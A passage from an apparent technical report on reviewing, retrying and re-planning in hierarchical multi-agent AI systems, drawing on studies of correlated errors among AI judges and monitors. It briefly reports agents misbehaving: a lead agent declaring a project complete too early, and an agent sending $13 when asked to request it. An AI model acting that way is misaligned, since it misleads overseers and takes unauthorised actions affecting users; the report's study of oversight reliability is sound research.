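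Such errors limit what reviewing the child's result can achieve. Suppose 5% of assignments contain an error that the criteria repeat. After one acceptance, an ordinary leaf does what it was assigned with probability 0.913, but does what the report needs with probability of only about 0.95 × 0.913 = 0.87. Adding reviewers who apply the same criteria, even if they are different models, could bring this close to 0.95 but not above it.

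Catching these errors requires comparing the assignment with the user's request. A reviewer in a new session could do this before the child starts, given the request, the assignment and the criteria but not the parent's reasons for writing them. A model from another family would be less likely to share the parent's reading of the request. If the request is ambiguous, as "sales by region" is here, only the user can settle what it means.

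## One supervisor reviewing everything, and panels of reviewers

A supervisor that reviews every result in the task tree becomes a weak point, even if it had no part in writing the assignments. Errors it tends to overlook can pass in every branch, and every result has to wait for its verdict. Splitting the results among three reviewers shortens the wait. If all three check every result, they may catch more errors, but this doesn't shorten the wait and may lengthen it.

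The false acceptance rate doesn't show how a reviewer's mistakes cluster. Suppose agents in all three branches of the sales report mistake prices with tax for prices without it. If the supervisor has an independent 20% chance of missing each wrong result, it accepts all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. It will almost certainly reject at least one, which may lead someone to the other two. But a supervisor that catches every error except tax mistakes also has an α of 0.2 if tax mistakes make up 20% of all errors, and it would accept all three results.

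### How long results wait

Suppose ten children each finish a result every 20 minutes, which makes 30 results an hour, and the supervisor can review 40 an hour. Results still queue, because several may arrive together and some reviews take longer than others. If arrivals and review times are random in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from handing in a result to getting a verdict is

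time in hours = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − results arriving per hour)

Here that is 6 minutes, including 1.5 minutes for the review itself. The total time rises steeply as the supervisor approaches its limit.

| Results arriving per hour | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 30 | 6 minutes |
| 35 | 12 minutes |
| 38 | 30 minutes |
| 39 | 1 hour |
| 40 or more | Grows without limit |

Rejected results add to the load because they are reviewed again after being redone. With the example's values, the supervisor accepts 69% of attempts. If the children keep handing in 30 new results an hour while other agents redo the rejected ones, the supervisor needs to make about 43 reviews an hour (30 ÷ 0.69). Working without a break, it accepts only 27.6 results an hour, so the backlog grows by about 2.4 an hour. Even a supervisor that never made a mistake would accept only 70% of attempts, so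 it would still need to make about 43 reviews an hour.

Limiting each leaf to two attempts would reduce the load to 39.3 reviews an hour, just within the supervisor's capacity. But each verdict would arrive almost an hour and a half after the work was submitted, and about 10% of leaves would end in escalation. If the child agents must wait for a verdict before starting anything new, the queue can never exceed ten, but they sit idle while they wait.

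The supervisor's context fills up too. If each review adds 5,000 tokens, 30 reviews an hour add 150,000 tokens. Opening a new session for each review avoids this, but a reviewer that sees one result at a time can't notice that two branches define a sale differently.

Dividing the 43 reviews equally among three supervisors would cut the average time to a verdict to under two and a half minutes. If each supervisor reviewed one branch, a blind spot unique to one of them would affect only that supervisor's branch.

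### Three reviewers for every result

Suppose instead that three reviewers check every result and all of them must accept it. If their errors are independent, α falls from 0.2 to 0.2³, or 0.008, and β falls from 0.9 to 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's false acceptances come from a blind spot they all share. Then 10% of wrong results pass every reviewer, however many there are. Each reviewer accepts one in nine of the other wrong results, independently of its colleagues, so for n reviewers

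α = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

The last two columns of the table give the probability that an ordinary leaf (p = 0.7) is correct once every reviewer has accepted it. False rejections are independent throughout.

| Reviewers | β | α, independent | α, shared blind spot | Correct, independent | Correct, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.111 | 0.979 | 0.944 |
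| 3 | 0.73 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.995 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.0003 | 0.100 | 0.9998 | 0.932 |

When the reviewers share a blind spot, the third reviewer adds nothing. Five reviewers are worse than two, because the extra three reject more good work and catch hardly any more errors.

The blind spot also changes which voting rule is best. If two of the three reviewers are enough to accept a leaf, an accepted leaf is correct with probability 0.945, about the same as when all three must accept. But the majority rule rejects only 3% of correct results, while unanimity rejects 27%. Without the blind spot, unanimity is safer: an accepted leaf is correct with probability 0.995, compared with 0.956 under the majority rule.

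Requiring every reviewer on a panel to accept a result makes the queue longer. Three independent reviewers would all accept only 51% of attempts, so with unlimited retries each of them would have to review nearly 60 results an hour.

### How often models share errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors matched more when two models came from the same company. They also matched more when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

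Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own. The judge gave most weaker models scores that were too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer that checks a figure by recalculating it could accept a wrong figure in the same way.

To measure what a panel is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

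effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

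Neither choosing judges from different companies nor weighting votes by each judge's accuracy helped much. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

The result was similar on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

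These experiments all use questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas reviewers of a report or a program usually write comments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would, although reviewers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same errors.

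Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested a panel much like the one in the example. Three small models from different families judged factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number or a wrong name. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would if their errors were independent, by a factor of 3.13 for wrong numbers and 18.13 for wrong names. In the example, the shared blind spot raises the α of three reviewers from 0.008 to 0.101, a factor of about 13, which is between the two measured values.

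### A more accurate reviewer or a more different one

For two reviewers with the same α, a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the probability that both accept a wrong result:

P(both accept | wrong) = α² + ρα(1 − α)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' false acceptances. With α = 0.2, independent reviewers both accept 4% of wrong results. The example's shared blind spot raises this to 11.1%, or ρ = 0.44. Zhou and Lin measured 0.40 and 0.37, so the example is slightly pessimistic compared with their figures.

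Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, comparing pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. In one test, they read each model's judgment from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring each pair seems much more useful than choosing by family.

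The formula shows why accuracy matters so much. At a correlation of 0.36, two reviewers with α = 0.2 both accept 9.8% of wrong results. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each reviewer's α to 0.1 reduces it to 4.2%.

Finding shared errors normally requires someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking both reviewers about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that it is greater, they share at least one error, and a program can detect this without doing the arithmetic. The test misses reviewers who both accept the false statement and reject the true one. It detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the models and data, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

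### Replacing a vote with evidence

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, the panel never unanimously accepted a false claim. This is a best case, because the references were known to be relevant and correct.

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 short programs by majority vote, counting a program as correct if it passed a full set of tests. The panel was right 82.44% of the time. When the panel split four to three, Shu replaced one of the majority's votes with the result of running a fifth of the tests, which raised accuracy to 85.62%. Using those tests alone gave 87.60%.

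In one case, the panel voted four to three against a correct formula for counting numbers that start or end with 1. One judge justified rejecting it with a mistaken derivation. The program passed the test run, which reversed the verdict.

The comparison favours the tests, because they came from the same set that defined a correct program, so a correct program could never fail them. But it does show the limits of checking only close votes. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred where at least five of the seven judges agreed, and changing one vote can't reverse such a majority.

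### A checker at every level

A system can avoid a central queue by creating reviewers along with the workers. *The Over-Complication Anomaly* (Mukkapati, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Ohio State University, describes a task tree in which two checkers review every agent's output. A "micro" checker looks for mistakes, and a "macro" checker then judges whether the whole answer is coherent and complete. Either can send the work back with comments. The parent can also reject a result that doesn't fit with its other children's results.

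All agents and checkers ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. The table compares the system with published scores for the same model used alone.

| Test | Model alone | With the tree and checkers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions that need reasoning | 67% | 74.6% |
| MMLU, questions on 57 subjects, many of them factual | 81.0% | 68.8% |

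Mukkapati suspects that the system split simple questions unnecessarily and that the checkers found imaginary faults in correct answers, which agents then reworked. This is plausible. If each checker independently accepts 90% of correct answers, the pair accepts only 81% at the first attempt, and on an easy question a new attempt is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. But the thesis reports no test of the system without the checkers, so their effect can't be separated from that of splitting the task. Each test was also run only once.

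The design solves the capacity problem but needs many model requests, about 170 per question. It does little about blind spots, because every checker is the same model as the worker.

### Specialists under a coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company reviews proposed changes to its own code. Up to seven reviewing agents examine each change, and most specialise in one area, such as security, performance or documentation. Their instructions list what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating agent, which uses the most capable model, then removes duplicates, drops findings it considers false or trivial, and gives the verdict.

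The seven specialists each check for different problems. Security may have only one specialist, so if that agent misses a weakness, the other six are unlikely to catch it. But one critical finding is enough to block a change if the coordinator agrees with it. Less serious findings count for less, and a change with a single warning still passes. Cloudflare deliberately chose this bias towards approval, which raises β but probably raises α as well.

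The amount of review depends on the risk. A change of up to ten lines normally gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of $0.20. Large changes and any that touch security-related files get the full team, at $1.68. In its first 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews, or about 182 an hour, with a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds. One coordinator could not have kept up at that rate, but each review has its own, so reviews don't queue behind one another.

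Within a review, the coordinator is still a single supervisor. It can discard a correct finding, and its context can fill up, so the system warns when the coordinator's prompt exceeds half of the estimated limit. Cloudflare also says its reviewers struggle to tell whether a change will break other systems. Adding more specialists to read the same code wouldn't fix that problem.

Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes, which suggests that it seldom blocked work they urgently needed. The override rate doesn't measure how many faulty changes passed, and Cloudflare gives no figure for that.

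### Removing the central gate

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, dropped its central reviewer. Wilson Lin's January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents writing a web browser over about a week. Planning agents split the work and worker agents wrote the code. At first, an "integrator" agent controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

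Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that all the work of hundreds of agents had to pass through a single integrator. Without it, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, an integrator handling them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each.

An earlier version had also overloaded its lead agent, which had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. The agent paused at random, did work itself and declared the project complete too early. In the final design, planners create further planners for parts of the project. Each worker sends a report, including any concerns, to the planner that requested the task, so no agent has to read everything.

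Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Afterwards, agents fixed errors as they came across them, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady. He suggests having an agent regularly copy the code and repair the remaining errors before release.

This is close to the opposite of a review gate, since other agents build on work that nobody has accepted. The approach suits code, where compilers and tests expose many errors quickly and agents can repair them later. The browser was also an experiment that Cursor never meant outsiders to use. A sales report offers fewer such signals, and it is too late to correct a figure once a manager has acted on it. Lin doesn't publish error rates with and without the integrator, so the posts show how much the gate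 slowed the work but not how many errors it stopped.

### When people are the reviewers

Agents can easily produce more work than people have time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

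| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on around three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Changes written by AI spent about 20% longer in human review than comparable changes by the same developers.

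The queue formula assumes that every result gets the same care however many are waiting. People under pressure can shorten the queue by checking less, and then the delay understates the problem because α may be rising. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and merging AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and are less likely to reveal careless approvals as fewer people read the code.

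## After a rejection: retry, repair, re-decompose or escalate

A system can respond to a rejection in five ways, from cheapest to dearest. Each fits a different fault.

| Response | Fault it fits | Example in the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same task with feedback | Bad execution | The agent overlooked the refunds |
| Repair the failed part | A missing precondition | The refunds are in a table that nobody exported |
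| Revise the remaining plan | Later tasks no longer fit the findings | The company redrew its regions in July, so last year's totals aren't comparable |
| Split the parent task differently | A wrong split | Two agents each clean half of the orders, so neither sees a duplicate that appears once in each half |
| Escalate | An impossible or unclear task | The company kept no record of refunds before March |

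Escalation needs little computation, but it takes up the time of a person or a more expensive model.

It often makes sense to try a cheap response first, even one that will probably fail. A retry always costs something, and it saves the cost of a new split only when it works. If the new split is certain to work, a retry is worth trying when

chance that the retry works > cost of the retry ÷ cost of the new split

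Splitting the data task again takes at least two leaf runs, so retrying one leaf needs about a one-in-two chance of success to be worthwhile. If the alternative is to redo all six leaves, a one-in-six chance is enough.

Each further rejection lowers that chance. Suppose 10% of leaves come from a split so bad that no attempt can be correct, and the rest are ordinary leaves with the example's values. The reviewer rejects 80% of attempts at the bad-split leaves and 31% of attempts at the ordinary ones. The probability that the split is bad is then 22% after one rejection, 43% after two and 66% after three. A limit on retries is therefore a crude way to detect bad splits, even if the reviewer gives no reasons.

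### Splitting a task only when it fails

*ADaPT* (2023) describes an early system that splits a task only after an executing agent has tried the whole task and failed. A planner then splits it, and each part goes through the same procedure. Easy tasks therefore stay whole, and a weaker model ends up with smaller parts than a stronger one. ADaPT beat earlier methods by up to 28.3 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 27 points on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 33 points on the crafting game TextCraft.

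The rule treats every failure as a sign that the task was too big. If the refunds are in a table that nobody exported, dividing "remove the refunds" into smaller steps doesn't help unless one of the steps happens to be to export that table.

### Repairing the failed part

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly looks for missing preconditions. The system keeps a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Before the agent acts on a new goal, and after a failure or a major change in the environment, a model checks whether the goal still serves the user's task and whether the agent can pursue it yet. If the goal is useful but blocked, the system puts the missing precondition on top of the stack. If the goal no longer serves the task, the system returns to the parent goal.

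Some failures get past these checks. After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model has to name a cause, which determines the response:

- For a missing precondition, the system adds the prerequisite as a new goal.
- For a temporary failure, it retries.
- For a wrong decomposition or a path that can't progress, it returns to the parent goal.

In one test, an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. Its first request failed because it hadn't logged in. The system added "log in" as a goal, and the agent then passed all ten checks. An agent using ReAct, a common single-agent method that alternates reasoning and actions, kept sending unauthorised or badly formed requests and passed only one of the checks.

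The table shows success rates on the harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs across simulated apps. The last two columns each show results with one of the two mechanisms removed.

| Model | ReAct | Full system | No checks before acting | No diagnosis after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.63% | 30.70% | 28.06% | 28.54% |
| GPT-4o | 30.22% | 31.65% | 29.50% | 26.62% |
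| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.12% | 59.95% | 52.52% | 51.56% |

For the small Qwen model, either mechanism alone produced most of the gain. For the other two models, having only one mechanism was worse than having neither. Removing the diagnosis also removed the limit on retries, so the last column doesn't isolate the value of naming the cause.

The system added a prerequisite in 34% to 94% of AppWorld runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and returned to a parent goal in 4% to 27%. With all three models, it returned more often on the harder tasks. On these benchmarks, at least, the agents diagnosed missing steps more often than wrong splits.

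*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much local repair saves. Its planner for household robots divides a task into subgoals, each with its own list of steps. When a step fails, a rule-based program works out the current state from the completed steps and finds the subgoal that failed. A language model rewrites only the remaining steps of that subgoal, and the program checks the new steps. If they break a rule, the model gets one more try. Completed steps and later subgoals do not change.

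The researchers introduced one failure into each simulated run. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE's local repair needed an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned the whole remaining task. Across these and longer tasks, local repair used 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls. The test favours local repair because the plans were good enough for every run to recover, so it doesn't show what happens when the subgoals themselves are wrong. The reduction also applies only to recovery. Overall, SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as a planner that writes its plan in one go.

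### Revising the rest of the plan

In ReCAP, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, the parent reconsiders its plan after every result, whether or not the child succeeded. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes a full, ordered list of subtasks.
2. It works on the first one. If that subtask is too big for a single action, the model makes a list for it in the same way.
3. When the subtask ends, the system puts the parent's latest reasoning and remaining list back into the model's context, next to the new observations.
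4. The model revises the remaining list and continues.

All levels share one context, so the parent sees what happened below it as well as the final result. Repeating the parent's plan keeps the plan from getting lost in a long history.

On Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, ReCAP completed 70% of the tasks in which every action finishes immediately and 53% of those in which some actions, such as cooking, take time. ReAct completed 38% and 24%, and ADaPT 40% and 14%. All three used GPT-4o. In one case, lettuce was on the chopping board that the agent needed for an onion. The ReAct agent repeatedly put the onion on top of the lettuce and took it off, while ReCAP moved the lettuce to an empty table.

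ReCAP's advantage over ReAct was smaller on shorter tasks. ReCAP scored 91% on ALFWorld against ReAct's 84%, and the two tied at 63.5% on a fact-checking benchmark where most tasks take fewer than ten steps. Running all of ALFWorld cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct.

Zhang and colleagues also tested variants on one hamburger recipe, which the full system completed 80% of the time. Success fell to 55% when the parent got back only the names of its subtasks without the reasoning behind them, and to 10% when the system was limited to three levels. The researchers didn't test a version that keeps its original subtask list after each result, so it remains unclear how much revising the list helps.

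A parent can also step in only when something goes wrong. In *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), when one child completes its task, the next normally starts immediately. If a child fails, reports uncertainty or needs a review, control returns to the parent, which can repair the work or change the plan. The parent therefore doesn't have to reconsider everything after each success, but this approach depends on children reporting their problems honestly.

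TaReD completed 69.3% of a set of difficult AppWorld tasks, compared with 51.3% for ReAct and 46.7% for ADaPT, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most or all of this lead seems to come from its other main feature, a searchable hierarchy of the benchmark's 457 tools. When Mao and colleagues replaced the hierarchy with the fixed selection of tools that the other methods used, TaReD's score fell to 51.3%, so its splitting and hand-back rules alone completed no more tasks than a single ReAct agent.

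In both comparisons, rival researchers adapted ADaPT to a new benchmark, so the results may understate what it can do. Still, ADaPT did worse than ReAct in two of the three tests, so splitting a task after a failure isn't reliably better than letting one agent carry on.

### Choosing between the work and the plan

In *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 197 of the 214 candidate proofs of open mathematical problems that it checked, and experts later accepted all 17 that it passed. The paper also found that a model working alone tends to abandon its whole strategy when one step gets difficult, then does the same with the next strategy, and never develops any of them far enough.

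QED therefore separates the plan from the proof. One agent writes a plan, which consists of precise intermediate claims and the links between them. Another writes a full proof that follows it, and verifying agents check the proof. If they reject it, an agent called the regulator reads their reports and chooses one of three responses:

- If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, the prover revises the proof.
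- If the plan has gaps, the planner changes it and the prover tries again.
- If the whole approach is flawed, the planner starts a new plan, with access to the old ones and the reasons they failed.

Each response has its own limit. In an example from An and colleagues, the limits are three proofs for each version of a plan, two versions of each plan and three plans, which allows up to 18 proofs in total.

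QED solved 5 of 18 research projects, some of which contained several problems. Counting the first proof and the first plan as one each, the 13 successful runs that used this method break down as follows:

| What the run needed | Runs |
|---|---|
| Only the first proof | 3 |
| Revisions of the proof | 5 |
| Revisions of the plan as well | 2 |
| A completely new plan | 3 |

Of the ten runs that needed a response after a rejection, five needed only a revised proof, and the other five succeeded only after the plan changed. All ten runs succeeded, so they can't show how often the regulator chose wrongly.

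QED solved both of the probability problems in a comparison with a simpler version, which has no separate plan or regulator and solved neither. Because the comparison removes the plan and the regulator together, it doesn't show whether choosing among three responses works better than a fixed rule such as always revising the proof twice and then starting again.

### Starting a new tree

The most drastic response short of escalation is to discard the whole tree. The planner in *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this when the work fails or the findings leave no plausible answer. It stops the remaining tasks, collects the well-supported findings from finished and unfinished reports, and builds a new tree for the original question with those findings in its context. It can do this at most once per question.

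In one example, the system had to find the third song in a list of 24 that a music blog posted on 27 December. The first tree didn't find the post, so the planner built a new one, keeping the candidate albums, the names of the blog's weekly features and a list of posts it had ruled out. The new tree included a search based on the weekly features, and the system then found the post and named the right song. A version that couldn't rebuild the tree gave the wrong answer, "Silent Night".

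On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the full system scored 92.0% and the version without rebuilding scored 89.5%, a difference of five questions. The full system rebuilt its tree for 35 questions and got 27 of them right, but it would probably have gotten most of those 27 right without rebuilding. When the system can't rebuild, it answers from the evidence it has, and that answer is often correct.

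Rebuilding also accounts for only part of the system's advantage. On the full benchmark, the system scored 89.73%, against 87.28% for a team of agents under one lead agent and 73.93% for ReAct. In another test on the 200 questions, the planner had to plan the full tree before seeing any results. The score fell to 90.5%, and the share of questions that needed a rebuild rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. Delaying some splits until earlier results are in seems to prevent some wrong ones.

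### Unclear and impossible tasks

A retry can't help much if the assignment leaves out something the child needs. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) tries to catch such cases before any work starts. A small trained model reads each subtask and the description of the agent assigned to it, and predicts how good the result will be. If the predicted quality is high, the agent gets the subtask. If it is low for every agent, the planner has to replan the subtask.

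In doubtful cases, the system looks for a similar subtask that one of the agents has already solved. If it finds one, the agents can probably do this kind of work and the problem is the wording, so the planner rewrites the assignment. If it finds none, the subtask is probably too complex, so the planner splits it. For example, a search for "the melting point of tin and copper" returned only the figure for copper, so the planner split it into two searches.

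With GPT-4o, this system answered 43.7% of 292 questions correctly, against 30.0% for a planner without these checks, but took about 2.2 times as long. Accuracy fell to 41.1% without the comparison with solved subtasks, 38.7% without the predictions and 36.6% without a further check for missing or redundant subtasks. The check on the whole plan thus contributed more than the method for choosing between rewriting and splitting.

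Some tasks are possible, but not for the agent assigned to them. When Mao and colleagues examined the fixed tool selections, they found strong evidence in 12% of tasks that the selection had left out a necessary tool. Retrying or splitting the task doesn't help an agent that lacks a necessary tool, because someone has to give it the tool. TaReD can search its full hierarchy, and it reports "insufficient" if that isn't enough.

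In other cases only the person who set the task can help. In one QED project, the system quickly returned a proof, but the experts saw that it covered only a degenerate case. The proof was valid for the problem as written, so they tightened the problem's conditions, and QED solved the new version. None of the experiments on these systems measured when it is worth asking a person instead of trying again.

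### Finding the fault

All of these choices depend on a correct diagnosis, and models have been poor at it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset, where people marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 weren't good enough for practical use. Those models are now old, so current ones may do better.

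*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. The first visible symptom may appear much later. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one run and a method can pick the right agent but the wrong action.

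To find the error in a log, Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving the part that must contain the error. *DCFA* (2026) explains that multi-agent logs are especially difficult because agents have different roles, see only part of what happens and depend on one another in complicated ways. Newer methods give the model more structure. In AgentRx, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a model first writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. AgentRx checks every step against these rules, and another model then looks for the error in the list of results instead of the raw log. The same review describes RootSE, the first benchmark for diagnosing failed runs of coding agents, where long stretches of code make the error harder to find.

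The tests are becoming more realistic too. *BLADE* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a successor dataset with natural and deliberately introduced failures from three kinds of system, including one whose agents debate and one whose agents work in a fixed sequence. The researchers removed data that would give away where the introduced errors were. They also tested methods without giving them the correct answer to the task, which a reviewer in a working system wouldn't have.

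A reviewer in a task tree knows which result it rejected, but the fault may lie in a result it accepted earlier. For example, if the cleaned file still contains refunds, retrying the task that computes regional totals won't correct them. The reviewer has to check the accepted inputs before it attributes the fault to the rejected task.

Bad execution can also look like a bad plan. When Deng and colleagues gave each leaf to a single agent instead of a team, the share of questions that needed a rebuild rose from 17.5% to 32.0%. The planner hadn't changed, but weaker work on the leaves led it to replace the whole tree more often. A new plan doesn't necessarily remove the error, either. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the new plan was typically based on the same false belief as the old one.

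### What happens to accepted work

When a parent splits its task again, some of its children may already have passed review. SAGE keeps completed steps and later subgoals that the failure didn't affect. ReCAP keeps its results in the context and changes only the list of remaining subtasks. HTN-Orchestrate uses the old findings as background but marks nothing in the new tree as done. This is safer if the old split was misleading, but agents may repeat some of the work.

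An accept verdict applies to one result, judged by specific criteria and built on specific inputs. After a re-decomposition, the new tree can reuse the result if the criteria and inputs stay the same. In the sales report, a new split of the data task might add an export of the refunds and separate leaves for removing duplicates and refunds, but it can still use the accepted export of the orders. If the new split also requires each customer's address in that export, the old file needs another review and will probably fail it.

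A review gate ensures that no other task has used the rejected result. But other tasks may have used its accepted siblings, and the new split may replace those siblings. If a later review finds refunds in a cleaned file that had already passed review, replacing the file makes the totals, the comparison and both texts out of date, so the system has to withdraw their accept verdicts. It can find these tasks by following the "must wait for" links.

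Replanning doesn't undo actions in the outside world. When Liu and colleagues' system returns to a parent goal, it drops the goals above it on the stack, but this doesn't reverse any payments or messages already sent. In one of their tests, the task was to request $13 from Stacy, but a comparison agent sent her $13 instead. A new plan would first have had to get the money back. It seems wise to delay such actions until the parent's result has passed review.

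### The cost of nested retries

When every level of the tree has its own retry limit, the limits multiply. Suppose the system allows three tries at each leaf and three ways of splitting the root and each of its children. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each new split has as many leaves as the old one and that the system reuses nothing.

| Levels with three tries | Most leaf runs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
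| Leaves | 18 |
| Leaves and the root's children | 54 |
| Leaves, the root's children and the root | 162 |

The total is 6 × 3³ = 162. If each leaf were split in two, there would be 12 leaves and four levels, and the maximum would be 12 × 3⁴ = 972.

Most reports would need far fewer leaf runs. With the example's values, the average is about nine if each parent passes whenever its children do. The high totals come from tasks that can't succeed as they stand. For instance, if nobody recorded the refunds, the cleaning leaf could make 27 wrong attempts. A reviewer that independently accepts each wrong result 20% of the time would have a 99.8% chance of accepting at least one of the 27, compared with 49% for three attempts. The extra attempts use more compute and make it very unlikely that the task will reach a person.

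A single limit on runs for the whole tree avoids this multiplication and also uses the runs better. If the six leaves share 12 runs, and any leaf can use as many of them as it needs, the reviewer accepts a result for all six in 95% of reports. With a separate limit of three runs per leaf, the system may use up to 18 runs but gets all six accepted in only 83% of reports, because a leaf that fails three times can't use the runs that other leaves didn't need.

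With the shared limit, one hopeless leaf can use up the runs that later leaves need. The system can prevent this by reserving one run for every leaf that hasn't started. It can also combine a shared limit with smaller ones. Liu and colleagues allow up to eight retries, four added prerequisites and three returns per goal, but all goals in a run on the harder AppWorld tasks share 60 actions. OneManCompany's project-wide budget has a similar effect, even if its review counter restarts for each new task.

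## Combining verdicts on the way up the tree

Once retries end, a parent has a verdict or score for each of its children. The system combines these into a single verdict or score for the parent using an aggregation rule, and repeats this at each level up to the root.

Suppose a reviewer scores each leaf of a finished sales report, giving it a 1 if it did its own job properly and a 0 if it didn't. The agent cleaning the orders left the refunds in, so that leaf gets a 0. The other five get a 1, although the last four worked from a wrong file.

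### Four rules, one set of scores

The strictest rule requires every child to pass. With scores of 0 and 1, this means multiplying them:

s(parent) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

OneManCompany resolves its parent tasks in this way. The data task scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does the report.

A weighted mean gives credit for each part:

s(parent) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to grade agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses. Its rubric is a tree that divides a good test into narrower requirements until each leaf is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent left a certain machine alone. Applied to the sales report with equal weights, the rule gives the data task a score of 0.5, the other two tasks 1, and the root 0.83.

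*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-research tasks, combines strictness with partial credit by marking some nodes of its rubric tree as critical. When a user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget, the budget is critical, while each piece of furniture earns partial credit. The rule is:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If every critical child scores 1, the parent gets the mean of its non-critical children.
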